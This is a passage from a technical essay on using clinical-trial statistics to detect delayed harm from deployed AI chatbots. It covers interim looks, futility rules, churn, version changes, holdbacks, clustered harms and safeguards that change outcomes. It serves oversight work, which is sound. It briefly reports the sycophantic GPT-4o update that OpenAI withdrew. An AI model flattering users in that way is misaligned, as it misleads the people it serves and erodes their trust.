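The first look, at 12 months, is unlikely to produce a signal, mainly because so little evidence has accumulated. Expected Z is about 1.0, so even the uncorrected threshold of 1.96 would give only about a one-in-six chance of a signal. By month 20, 63% of the trial's events have occurred, but the chance of having seen a signal is still only 18%. It rises to 82% over the next eight months, partly because more events occur and partly because more of them come from patients who are past the fourth month.

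The design is meant to detect a benefit, but its choice of tests would also suit a harm monitor. Early looks can reveal only immediate harm, which the logrank test is best at detecting. The design adds the late-weighted test once late follow-up data are available.

### Giving up too soon

A monitoring board that saw no difference at month 20 might want to stop the trial. Many trials set a futility boundary for this decision, a value of Z so low that continuing seems pointless. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, a good boundary is likely to stop a trial when the treatment has no effect and unlikely to stop it when it has one.

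In harm monitoring, stopping for futility means deciding that the new model is probably no worse and moving the comparison group to it. Stopping too soon is a more serious mistake here than in a drug trial, where it may mean losing a useful drug. If the new model is harmful, stopping too soon exposes everyone to it and removes the comparison group the developer needs to detect the harm.

Futility rules often use conditional power, the probability that the final result will be significant given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula for a final threshold of 1.96:

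conditional power = Φ((Z√t + m(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

Here t is the information fraction, Z is the current result and m is the expected Z at the end under the assumed effect. If the developer assumes the current trend will continue, m is Z/√t.

In the running example with a 12-week delay, the expected Z at week 13, halfway through, is 0.31. Conditional power calculated from the current trend is then less than 2%. But the true chance of a signal at week 26 is 89%, because the new model's extra harm has only just begun and will continue in every remaining week.

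A common rule stops the study when conditional power under the current trend is below 20%. At week 13, that means stopping if Z is below 0.97. The rule would stop 83% of studies in which the models are equally harmful, but also 74% of those with the 12-week delay, and it would cut the power to detect the delayed harm from 82% to 25%. The rule does better at week 19.5, when it would stop 91% of studies in which the models are equally harmful and 32% of those with delayed harm.

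If the extra harm starts after 18 weeks, no stopping rule applied at week 13 can detect it. The two models are equally harmful until week 18, so any rule would stop the study at week 13 exactly as often as it would if the new model never became more harmful.

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues warn against relying on the current trend even when there is no delay. In a trial with 90% power, applying the 20% rule at six looks cuts the power to 69%. They describe a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib that stopped recruiting in 2011 because its conditional power had fallen to 10%. By the final analysis a year later, the drug had a statistically significant benefit. A later review gave several possible causes for the reversal, including chance and differences between two ways of judging whether a tumour had grown.

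They recommend calculating conditional power under the effect that the trial was designed to find, which would have given 62% for nintedanib. In the running example, this means assuming a hazard ratio of 1.5 for the remaining weeks. The 20% rule at week 13 would then stop only 2% of studies with the 12-week delay and only 5% of harmless ones, so it would be of little use.

Rules that allow for a delay can do better if they wait for enough late follow-up. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) tests a rule that averages the chance of success over expert opinion about how long the delay will be. When half of the information had been collected, the rule stopped 69% of simulated trials in which the drug was useless and 6% of those in which its benefit began after three months. By then the data already showed part of the delayed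 effect, which is not true of the running example at week 13.

Most trial statisticians who write about delayed effects see little use for futility rules. Jiménez and colleagues advise against them because they are too likely to stop a trial of an effective drug. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) adds that by the time of the look, a trial has usually recruited most of its patients and spent most of its money, so stopping saves little. Stopping early also saves little with a deployed model, since keeping some users on the old model for another three months costs the developer fairly little.

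An early look is even less informative about late harm when users join at different times. In the running example, everyone starts in week 0, so by week 19.5 about 38% of user-weeks come from users past their twelfth week. If users had joined steadily over the first 13 weeks, the share would be 17%.

*FLEX-CP-DT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for trials that count every event a patient has, such as repeated asthma attacks. The usual model assumes a constant event rate, so an interim estimate is biased towards the rate early in treatment. The paper's method estimates the rate separately for each stage of treatment, then combines the stages in the proportions that the finished trial will have. In simulations, it led to better futility decisions than the usual model when the effect was delayed, and did about as well when it was not. The method needs some patients in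 every stage, so it can't estimate the rate of harm after 12 weeks of using a model if nobody has used it that long.

### What an all-clear needs

Before giving an all-clear, a developer who has found no signal of harm still has to show that the data are inconsistent with a stated amount of harm. This requires an upper confidence bound on the hazard ratio.

The bound must also come from the part of the follow-up in which the harm would appear. In the running example with a 12-week delay, users past their twelfth week face a hazard ratio of 1.5. But the expected counts through week 13 are 135 events under the new model and 130 under the old, which give a hazard ratio of 1.04 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.32. That interval seems to rule out 1.5. Week 13 alone has only 15 expected events against 10, and its interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3, which includes 1.5.

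US drug regulators have used confidence bounds in this way. Fleming, Hampson and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring overall survival in pivotal trials in indolent cancers*, describe the rules that the FDA adopted in 2008 after signs that some diabetes drugs might cause heart attacks and strokes. A company had to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.8 before selling a new drug and a ratio of 1.3 by the end of the trial. If the drug is in fact harmless, a trial needs 122 events to have a 90% chance of ruling out 1.8, and 611 events for 1.3. The general formula is

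events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

where the margin is the hazard ratio to rule out. For delayed harm, the developer should apply this formula only to events from user time beyond the suspected onset. If the models are equally harmful, the running example has 20 such events a week.

| Hazard ratio to rule out | Events needed after the suspected onset | Length of study, onset after 12 weeks | Length of study, onset after 18 weeks |
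|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 18 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 1.5 | 256 | 25 weeks | 31 weeks |
| 1.3 | 611 | 43 weeks | 49 weeks |

To rule out a harm rate 1.5 times the old model's with 256 events, the developer needs a split no worse than about 138 under the new model to 118 under the old. Even then, the result covers only the weeks of use in the data. The developer could accurately say that harm in weeks 13 to 25 of use is less than 1.5 times as frequent as under the old model, but calling the new model safe would require guessing about later weeks, such as week 40.

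A developer could use the FDA's two margins in stages, offering the model to more users after ruling out a ratio of 1.8 but keeping the comparison group until it had ruled out 1.3. Fleming and colleagues point out that the first step is weak. With 122 events, the estimated ratio has to be below 1.26 to rule out 1.8, and a drug whose true ratio is 1.3 would pass 43% of the time. They prefer to state the same margin at every look, so that everyone can see how high the risk of a false all-clear is early on.

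Their guidelines don't limit the total risk of a false all-clear over several looks, because the trial continues after a favourable early result. A developer who plans to disband the comparison group at the first all-clear won't have later comparison data to correct a mistake, and so should divide the allowed risk of a false all-clear among the looks, as is done with alpha.

Before concluding that a model isn't causing harm, a developer also has to measure the harm directly. Fleming and colleagues cite a trial of the drug venetoclax in 291 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drug cut the hazard of disease progression or death by more than a third, yet the hazard of death alone was twice as high as on placebo. Similarly, an AI model could get better user ratings while causing more harm.

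### The rofecoxib trial, where harm seemed to come late

The opposite mistake is to see a delay that may not exist. The best-known case involves rofecoxib (Vioxx), the painkiller in one of Pocock's examples. The APPROVe trial tested whether taking the drug for three years would prevent bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The trial stopped in September 2004, two months early, because of heart attacks and strokes, and the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug.

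In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005), Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported confirmed thrombotic events in 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. They wrote that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months.

| Period | Events, rofecoxib | Events, placebo | Rate per 100 patient-years, rofecoxib | Rate per 100 patient-years, placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
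|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 | 26 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

Much of the apparent late harm from rofecoxib depends on a drop in the placebo group's event rate. Between the first 18 months and the second, that rate fell by two thirds, while the rate on rofecoxib rose by less than a third. The relative risks therefore make the drug look nearly harmless at first and dangerous later, but the placebo group had only six events in the second 18 months.

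The early data did not show that the drug was safe for 18 months, because the confidence interval for that period reaches 2.15 and so includes 1.92, the relative risk for the whole trial. If rofecoxib had raised the risk by a constant factor of 1.92, the two groups would still have looked this similar in the first 18 months about 8% of the time. The researchers also chose the 18-month cutoff after seeing the results, which makes it easier to find a striking contrast.

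The APPROVe trial's main formal evidence for a delay was a test of whether the hazard ratio changed over time, which gave a P value of 0.01. The plan specified using the logarithm of time, but the analysis used time itself. The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co corrects APPROVe trial analysis* reports that Merck found the error while reviewing later data from the study. The planned test gave a P value of 0.07.

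In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that deleted the statements about 18 months. The revised text, quoted in *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006), describes the separation of the curves at 18 months only as an impression from looking at the graph.

Merck faced more than 10,000 lawsuits, and Smith (2006) reported for CNN that its lawyers had made the 18-month finding an important part of their defence. The journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe, according to Physician's First Watch, a newsletter from the journal's publisher. Merck still maintained that the risk began after 18 months.

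The correction did not prove that the harm was immediate either. HealthDay's *NEJM issues correction on 2005 Vioxx study* reported that the groups had diverged before 18 months, a stronger claim than the correction made. It also quoted the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who argued that the curves in a newly released report began to separate within four to six months.

The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), added follow-up after patients stopped treatment and used a somewhat different set of outcomes. It found 59 events on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.79 that "did not substantially change over time". The data were compatible with an early increase in risk.

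A deployed model with few harm events could easily give the same false impression of a delay. In the running example with immediate harm, the expected counts after four weeks are 60 harm events for the new model and 40 for the old one, and the new model has only about a 2% chance of appearing no worse. If harms were ten times rarer, the expected counts would be 6 and 4, and the chance would be 32%. A developer who saw no early difference might conclude that the harm began in week 5 and tell new users that their first month would be safe. Before announcing a delay, a developer should run a planned test of whether the hazard ratio changed over time and publish the confidence interval for the early weeks.

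### Four-week chatbot trials and a four-day release

Published trials of how chatbots affect people have been short. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot in different ways, such as by text or voice. Voice looked helpful at low levels of use, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the difference between light and heavy users may come from differences between the people rather than from the chatbot.

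A larger French trial found harm within a month. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half the participants to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that they found the conversations pleasant.

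The French result is a good reason to keep some alpha for early looks, since at least some effects of chatbots appear within four weeks. But it compares daily AI conversations with ordinary life, not a new model with an old one. Two models could both make people lonelier and still have a hazard ratio of 1 between them.

The trial was large enough to detect small changes in averages, but not changes in the rate of rare harms. Fréget and colleagues planned for 10,000 participants, expected 8,000 to finish, and aimed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.06 standard deviations. At the running example's hazard of one per 10,000 user-weeks, 12,365 people would have about five harm events in four weeks, and 981 people would probably have none. A 90% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.5 would have required about 2% of the French participants to suffer the harm within the month.

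Neither trial can detect harm that starts in the second month, however many people take part. The French plan had one survey at the start and one at the end, with no later follow-up, so it also can't show whether the loneliness faded, lasted or grew. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a study that followed adults in four countries for 12 months. The results suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that this may make them lonelier over time. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes in people's lives could explain part of the link.

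The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 might seem like a case of delayed harm, because small tests before launch had looked favourable. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A simpler explanation is that the problem was probably there during the tests, since staff could recognise it so soon after release. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had already felt that the model was slightly off. The tests did not track sycophancy, so a longer one might have missed the problem too.

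The update may also have had slower effects, such as deepening some users' dependence on the chatbot. But hardly anyone used the model for more than five days, so the episode provides no evidence about what months of use would have done.

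## Where deployed users differ from a fixed group of patients

A clinical trial usually enrols a fixed group of patients and keeps each on one treatment. Users of a deployed model join and leave at will, and the developer often changes the model while they are using it. The logrank test can handle much of this, but only if the developer plans for it.

### Users who join late or leave early

Each user's record has two time scales. Calendar time is the same for everyone, so a holiday or an alarming news story affects all users on the same date. Time since exposure starts at zero on each user's first day with the model, and delayed harm depends on this second scale. In the running example the two scales match, because everyone starts in week 0 and nobody leaves.

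The power to detect a delayed harm depends on how much user time lies beyond the onset. For a study of T weeks and an onset L weeks after exposure begins, the share is

everyone starts together and stays: (T − L)/T

users join at a steady rate and stay: ((T − L)/T)²

a fraction c leaves each week and newcomers replace them, long after launch: e^(−cL)

With 26 weeks and a 12-week onset, the first two shares are 54% and 29%. The second is the square of the first because total user time forms a triangle, and the user time beyond the onset forms a smaller triangle of the same shape. If 5% of users leave each week, the third share is 55%.

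The third formula applies only to a service in which both models have run side by side for months. No user can have 12 weeks of exposure until 12 weeks after launch, whatever the turnover, so the share over the first 26 weeks is (14/26) × e^(−0.6), or 30%.

The table gives every pattern the same 2.6 million user-weeks per group as the running example. The last column comes from the 1/f² rule.

| Pattern | User time beyond 12 weeks | Post-onset share of events (f) | Power at week 26 | Events needed for 90% power |
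|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts together and stays | 54% | 0.59 | 82% | 730 |
| Users join steadily and stay | 29% | 0.34 | 36% | 2,240 |
| New launch, 5% weekly turnover | 30% | 0.34 | 37% | 2,160 |
| Long-running service, 5% weekly turnover | 55% | 0.60 | 83% | 700 |

A developer who launches a model into a busy service but plans for a fixed group will therefore expect to need 730 events but will need about three times as many.

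Turnover of 5% a week is a realistic assumption. *State of AI* (2026) found high churn on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models and has many developers among its users. In two of the best-retained groups, people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% of users remained in the fifth month, which corresponds to losing about 4% a week. Later groups kept far fewer. If turnover were 10% a week, only 16% of user time in the first 26 weeks would come after a user's twelfth week of use.

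Some OpenRouter users left a model and later came back. The developer has to decide in advance whether an absence resets the exposure clock. A reset is probably right if the harm is a dependence that fades after a month away, but probably wrong if it is a false belief that the user still holds.

Calendar time causes a separate problem when the share of users on each model changes. Suppose a developer has 200,000 users and puts 10% of them on the new model for 13 weeks, then 50% for the next 13. The models are equally harmful, but the background harm rate doubles in week 14 for a reason unrelated to either model. Over the whole period the new model has 1.83 harm events per 10,000 user-weeks and the old one has 1.36, because most of the new model's exposure came after the rate doubled. A test that pooled all the weeks would give a Z of about 4.

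Comparing users only within the same calendar week removes the false difference, because the new model's expected share of events is then 10% in each early week and 50% in each later one. The developer can still give more weight to events among users who are past a suspected onset of harm.

### Users who leave because of harm

The logrank test assumes that leaving is unrelated to harm. This assumption fails when users quit because the model upsets them or start discussing their problems with a competitor's chatbot instead. It also fails when the developer bans people whose conversations have become dangerous.

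In this example, each group starts with 10,000 users, and by week 12 the new model has distressed twice as many users as the old one. Over the following weeks, 5% of distressed users and 0.5% of the others have a harm event. Half of the distressed users on the new model quit in week 12, while the distressed users on the old model stay.

| | Old model | New model if nobody quit | New model as observed |
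|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed users | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Other users | 9,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Harm events | 95 | 140 | 90 |
| Share harmed | 0.95% | 1.40% | 1.00% |

The new model would harm 47% more users than the old one if no users quit, but the observed difference is 5%. If a few more distressed users had quit, the new model would have looked safer than the old one.

Online businesses have the same problem with revenue. Simionato and Li (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, warn that a change to a streaming service can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet lose value overall because it drives users away.

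Inverse weighting corrects the bias by giving users who stay extra weight to represent similar users who left. Each distressed user on the new model had a 50% chance of staying, so each one who stayed counts as 1/0.5 = 2 users. The weighted total is 50 × 2 + 40 = 140 harm events among 10,000 users, which is correct.

This weighting works only if the developer can tell which users were distressed before they left and how likely those users were to stay. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, point out that a repeated test with inverse weights controls false alarms only if the weights are exactly right. Very small chances of staying also make the result depend on a few heavily weighted events. If only 2% of the 2,000 distressed users stayed, the developer would expect two harm events among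 those 40 and would have to count each one 50 times.

Another approach treats leaving as a competing risk, an event after which the user can no longer experience the monitored harm. In the TITE-Safety method, Martens and colleagues count a patient with a competing event as a whole patient without the harm, and a patient with incomplete follow-up as a fraction of a patient.

This choice can change the test's result. Suppose a developer tolerates harm to 1% of users within 12 weeks. Of 10,000 users, 3,000 quit unharmed after three weeks, and 95 of the remaining 7,000 are harmed. If quitting is a competing risk, the expected number of harmed users is 100 and Z is −0.5. If each quitter counts as a quarter of a user, because they stayed for three of the 12 weeks, the expected number is 77.5 and Z is 2.0.

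Counting quitters as whole users measures how many people were harmed while using the model. That is reasonable for patients who die of something else, but it makes a model look safer if it drives people away. For harm monitoring, the fractional count is the better default, with inverse weights if the developer knows enough about who left.

The developer should also compare how many users leave each group every week. Unequal numbers may mean that the groups are losing different kinds of users, though equal numbers don't rule this out. A short survey of a random sample of leavers would show whether some had been harmed before they left.

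### Models that change before the harm appears

Many models have a successor before a harm that takes 12 weeks to appear can be seen. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list new versions of its Opus model on 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026. The gaps average just over eight weeks, and the longest is ten. Anthropic released the successor to another model, Fable 5, after exactly 12 weeks, but it had suspended access to Fable 5 for 19 days of that time.

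OpenAI releases models at a similar pace. GPT-5.6 came two months after GPT-5.5, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. Older versions often stay available for a while, but users can't always stay on them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that when the company withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. GPT-5.1 had launched only the previous November, according to 9to5Mac.

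If a developer releases a new version every eight weeks, monitoring can attribute harm that takes 12 weeks to appear to the wrong version. Suppose the developer moves all its users to version A, then to B at week eight and to C at week 16. Version A makes some users dependent, and the extra harm begins 12 weeks after they first use it and lasts for eight weeks. B and C cause no extra harm themselves. The normal rate is 10 events a week.

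| Version in use | Weeks | Harm events | Normal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–8 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 9–16 | 100 | 80 |
| C | 17–24 | 100 | 80 |

Version A looks harmless, and B has a Z of 2.2 against the known baseline. A developer who responded by rolling back to A would restore the version that caused the harm.

The easiest fix is to keep comparing users by the model they were first assigned, even after everyone has switched to a newer one. Trial statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. If 100,000 randomly chosen users get version A for eight weeks while another 100,000 stay on the old model, and then both groups move to version B, the first group will have about 120 harm events in weeks 13 to 20 and the second about 80. A test planned for those weeks has 81% power to detect this difference. The developer only needs to keep a record of each user's original group, and no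 one has to stay on an outdated model during the follow-up.

This won't help if the harm requires 12 continuous weeks on the same kind of model. If versions A, B and C all encourage dependence, the groups become equally dependent after the switch, so comparing one version with the next will show little difference.

Smaller changes also matter. OpenAI lists four changes to ChatGPT's Instant models between 22 January and 16 March 2026: a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), an update to GPT-5.2, the move to GPT-5.3 and an update to that. OpenAI also made a change by mistake. On 10 January, when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on the standard and light settings, it unintentionally did the same on the extended setting, which it corrected on 4 February. To reconstruct what users were exposed to, a developer needs a log of which model, prompt, settings and filters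 produced each answer.

The log would also record when a conversation was switched to a different model. In October 2025 OpenAI was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic selection or a model without extended reasoning. If a developer compared two models under such a rule, both groups' most dangerous conversations would go to the same third model, and the comparison would miss any difference in how the two models handle a crisis.

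Users also switch models by choice. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in the latest month, although the typical application sent all its text to one. These applications are programs, and people who have several chatbot apps may switch more often.

When users switch between models, the models look more alike. If users assigned to the new model spend a fifth of their time on the old one, and harm is proportional to use, the hazard ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.4, and a test with 90% power needs about 370 events instead of 256. If the comparison group also spends a fifth of its time on the new model, the ratio falls to 1.27 and the test needs about 720 events. Sorting users by the model they used would be worse, because people may switch when they start to feel harmed. The developer should keep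 users in their original groups and, where possible, prevent switching within its own product.

### The cost of a long-term comparison group

Detecting harm that builds up over several similar versions requires keeping a group of users on an old version. Companies already keep such groups, called holdbacks or holdouts, to measure long-term business effects.

Old models are expensive to keep running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires them to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice (under nine weeks), but its latest models have provisional retirement dates at least a year after release, so a 26-week comparison is technically possible. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also commits the company to preserving the weights (the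 numbers that define a model), so it could bring an old model back for a study.

The ethical case against keeping a group of users on the old model depends on which model is safer, and the developer doesn't know that at the start. If the new model would cut the number of people harmed in a group of 100,000 from 10 a week to 7, keeping that group on the old model for 26 weeks means 78 more people are harmed. Most of them would never know they had been in the group. GPT-5 gave far fewer sycophantic answers than GPT-4o in early tests, so keeping a group on GPT-4o for long would have been hard to defend.

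Several precautions reduce the cost:

- Set a boundary for benefit as well as harm, and end the holdback if the new model proves safer. In this example, the expected Z passes 1.96 in favour of the new model after about seven weeks.
- Keep the group small. A company with millions of users on the new model needs only about half as many comparison users as an equal split would, because the new model's harm rate is then known almost exactly.
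- Give both groups urgent safety fixes. The study then measures the remaining differences between the models, which are the ones nobody understands yet.
- Ask for volunteers and randomise among them. The comparison stays fair, though volunteers may differ from other users.

### What long online experiments have found

Consumer platforms have more experience with long experiments than AI developers do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last from three days to three months, and one survey of 13 organisations found that most run for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more.

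The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who can't wait for long-term results, but the size of an effect often changes. At the music service Pandora, the effect of extra advertising after a year could be more than double the effect after two months.

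A change in how a social media platform ranks posts can take about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures about 27% of it and a six-month test 98%.

When reversals do happen, they often involve content quality, which is closer to AI harm than most of what platforms test. Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A short test would have missed this reversal, but running the long one meant showing people worse content for two years.

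This record may make late reversals look rarer than they are. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long ones rarely include dramatic changes, and that little systematic evidence is public. The outcomes are also common ones, such as daily visits. Platforms usually predict a long-term effect from the short-term effect on the same measure. Harm events are infrequent, one-time events, and the experts warn that this method can work badly for events of that kind.

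### Heavy users and earlier exposure

A small share of users often accounts for much of the exposure. If one user in ten sends nine times as many messages as each of the others, that tenth sends half of all messages. If harm is proportional to use, half of the harm events will come from them too.

Short experiments exaggerate this imbalance because they mostly enrol active people. Suppose half of a service's users visit daily and half visit on one random day a month. If an experiment enrols everyone who visits in a given week, about 81% of its participants will be daily users. The developer can instead assign everyone with an account, active or not, and report results separately by how much people used the service before the study. Grouping people by their use during the study works poorly because the new model may have changed it.

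The harm rate per message can hide an increase in harm. If a new model leads people to send 50% more messages and suffer 50% more harm, the rate per message stays the same, but the hazard per user-week rises by half. The user-week is the better unit because the extra use is part of the new model's effect.

The heaviest users of a product may also have the most mixed exposure, because their answers can come from more than one model. Since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking have received answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

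Most people in a study will have used an earlier model, sometimes for years. Trials can exclude patients who have already taken a similar drug, or analyse them separately, but a developer who excluded earlier users would have few people left. If past use causes five extra harm events a week in each group of the running example, each group starts at 15 events a week, and power to detect harm delayed by 12 weeks falls from 82% to 67%. The developer can analyse newcomers separately, since they have no earlier exposure to its models, but there will be fewer of them and some will have used a rival's model.

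### Repeated harms and shared accounts

The logrank test treats harm events as independent. So do the tests that Dolin and colleagues propose for medical AI, at least within each period. Harms to users are often linked, because one person can be harmed many times and people in the same family, school or company influence each other.

A developer who wants to count every harm, not just each user's first, can use

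Z = (H1 − H0) / √(Σh²)

where H1 and H0 are the total harms under the new and old models, and h is the number of harms to each harmed user. If every h is 1, this is the same as the earlier shortcut.

Suppose 30 users of the new model and 20 users of the old one are harmed once each, and one more user of the new model is harmed 40 times. The totals are 70 and 20. The ordinary shortcut gives 50/√90, or 5.3, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference. The corrected formula gives 50/√1,650, or 1.2, because most of the difference comes from one person who could equally have been assigned to the other group.

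For clusters of people, the correction depends on the cluster size, m, and the correlation between members' outcomes, r. If each person's outcome has variance v, the total for a cluster has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv. Dividing by mv, the variance without correlation, gives the inflation:

1 + (m − 1)r

The table applies this to the running example when every member of a cluster gets the same model. Power is for the 12-week delay.

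| Cluster | m | r | Variance inflation | False alarm rate if ignored | Power after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 4 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 3.4% | 77% |
| School year or small company | 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 15% | 34% |
| Large business customer | 500 | 0.01 | 5.99 | 21% | 22% |

These correlations are high for a rare harm. About 0.26% of users on the old model have a harm event within 26 weeks. If r is 0.05 and one member of a cluster has a harm event, each other member has about a 5% chance of having one too, which is about 20 times the usual rate. A correlation that high is plausible for a scam or a dangerous challenge that spreads through a school, but less plausible for a private delusion.

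If the developer randomises individuals instead, members of the same cluster fall into both groups and most of the inflation cancels out. But the developer can only randomise people it can tell apart. A family may share one account, and a business may serve thousands of people through a single account. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let businesses identify which of their customers each request is for (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The stated purpose was to let Anthropic restrict or ban one customer instead of a whole organisation, but such profiles could also help a developer randomise individuals and count their harms correctly.

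One person may have several accounts, and these may fall into different groups, which dilutes the comparison just as switching does. Someone who opens a new account after a ban also looks like a new user, so a harm in their twentieth week of use may be recorded in the first. Linking accounts by payment details would fix some of this but would reduce users' privacy.

### Harm to other people

Chatbots can harm people who don't use them, such as the victim of a scam or the family of a user in crisis. These people have no first day of use from which to measure the time to harm, so the developer can attribute the harm to the user whose conversation led to it and measure from that user's first day with the model. A scammer with 500 victims then counts as one user with 500 harms, and the formula for repeated harms applies. If nobody can identify the user, the harm can't be counted in either group.

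The new model can harm users of the old one, for example by helping scammers who target them. Suppose a quarter of the new model's extra harm falls on the comparison group. In the running example with immediate harm, the weekly counts become 13.75 for the new model's group and 11.25 for the comparison group, instead of 15 and 10. The new model still causes five extra harm events a week, but the difference between the groups is only 2.5, and the expected Z at week 26 falls from 5.1 to 2.5.

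*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) warns that exposure across groups might have contaminated the estimate from its four-week experiment on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit. The experiment tested whether different job recommendations would stop people from leaving, with about 20,000 users in each group.

The usual remedy is to assign whole schools, companies or regions to one model, so that people who affect each other are in the same group. This brings back the variance inflation. In the example where a quarter of the harm spills over, the spillover halves the test's expected Z, as a variance inflation of 4 would. Assigning whole clusters is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents most of the spillover and the inflation is well below 4.

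### Safeguards that change the outcome

A developer that acts on signs of danger changes the harm rate it is trying to measure. Hospitals have the same problem with algorithms that predict which patients will get worse. Doctors treat the patients with high predicted risk, and many of these patients then do well, which makes the predictions look wrong.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers simulated a sudden decline in the algorithm's accuracy and compared several ways of detecting it. All were versions of CUSUM, a method that keeps a running total of errors and signals when any recent stretch has been unusually bad.

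The method that ignored the doctors' actions was the fastest to detect the change when predictions became worse for every patient, but one of the slowest in some other cases. Inverse weighting corrected for treatment but was usually less powerful than checking whether each prediction was overconfident given the treatment the patient received. Randomising the treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those who didn't, because doctors were already leaving more patients without one.

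The 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues shows that doctors' trust in an algorithm can delay the detection of a decline in its performance. The paper monitored only untreated patients. When the decline was worst among high-risk patients and doctors followed the algorithm closely, most of those patients were treated and therefore excluded from the data, so the alarm came much later.

Frequent updates had a similar effect. After a large shift, retraining the algorithm on new data delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. After a small shift, retraining often fixed the problem before the monitor signalled, and the monitor signalled less than half the time. A missed alarm does no damage if the update has solved the problem, but a chatbot developer can't assume this when harm is delayed, because users exposed before the update may still be hurt later.

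Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide whether it is monitoring the model or the whole product. If it wants to know whether ChatGPT users are coming to more harm, it should count harm with all the safeguards running. If it also sells the model to businesses that don't use those safeguards, it may learn little about harm to their customers from a low count in its own app.

Estimating the model's own effect would require some variation in who gets a safeguard. Withholding help at random from people in acute distress would be unethical, but the developer could randomise borderline cases, where nobody knows whether the safeguard does more good than harm. The developer could then weight each case by the inverse of its known chance of getting the safeguard. Those weights would be exact, unlike weights estimated from users' decisions to leave, but the results would apply only to borderline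 cases.

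## Tests that allow a look at any time

Alpha spending doesn't suit a service that staff watch every day with no planned end, because the developer has to choose a planned total of harm events. Once monitoring passes that total, the error guarantee doesn't cover later tests, but choosing a larger total slows the detection of immediate harm. Suppose staff in the running example check the data after every event. With a planned total of 520 events, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires an excess of 2.2414 × √520, or about 51 events, under the new model. Immediate harm produces that excess in about 10 weeks. If the developer plans for five years and 5,200 events, the required excess is 162 events, which takes 32 weeks to reach.

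Tests based on e-values need no planned total and no schedule of looks, and their threshold never changes.

### Evidence as winnings

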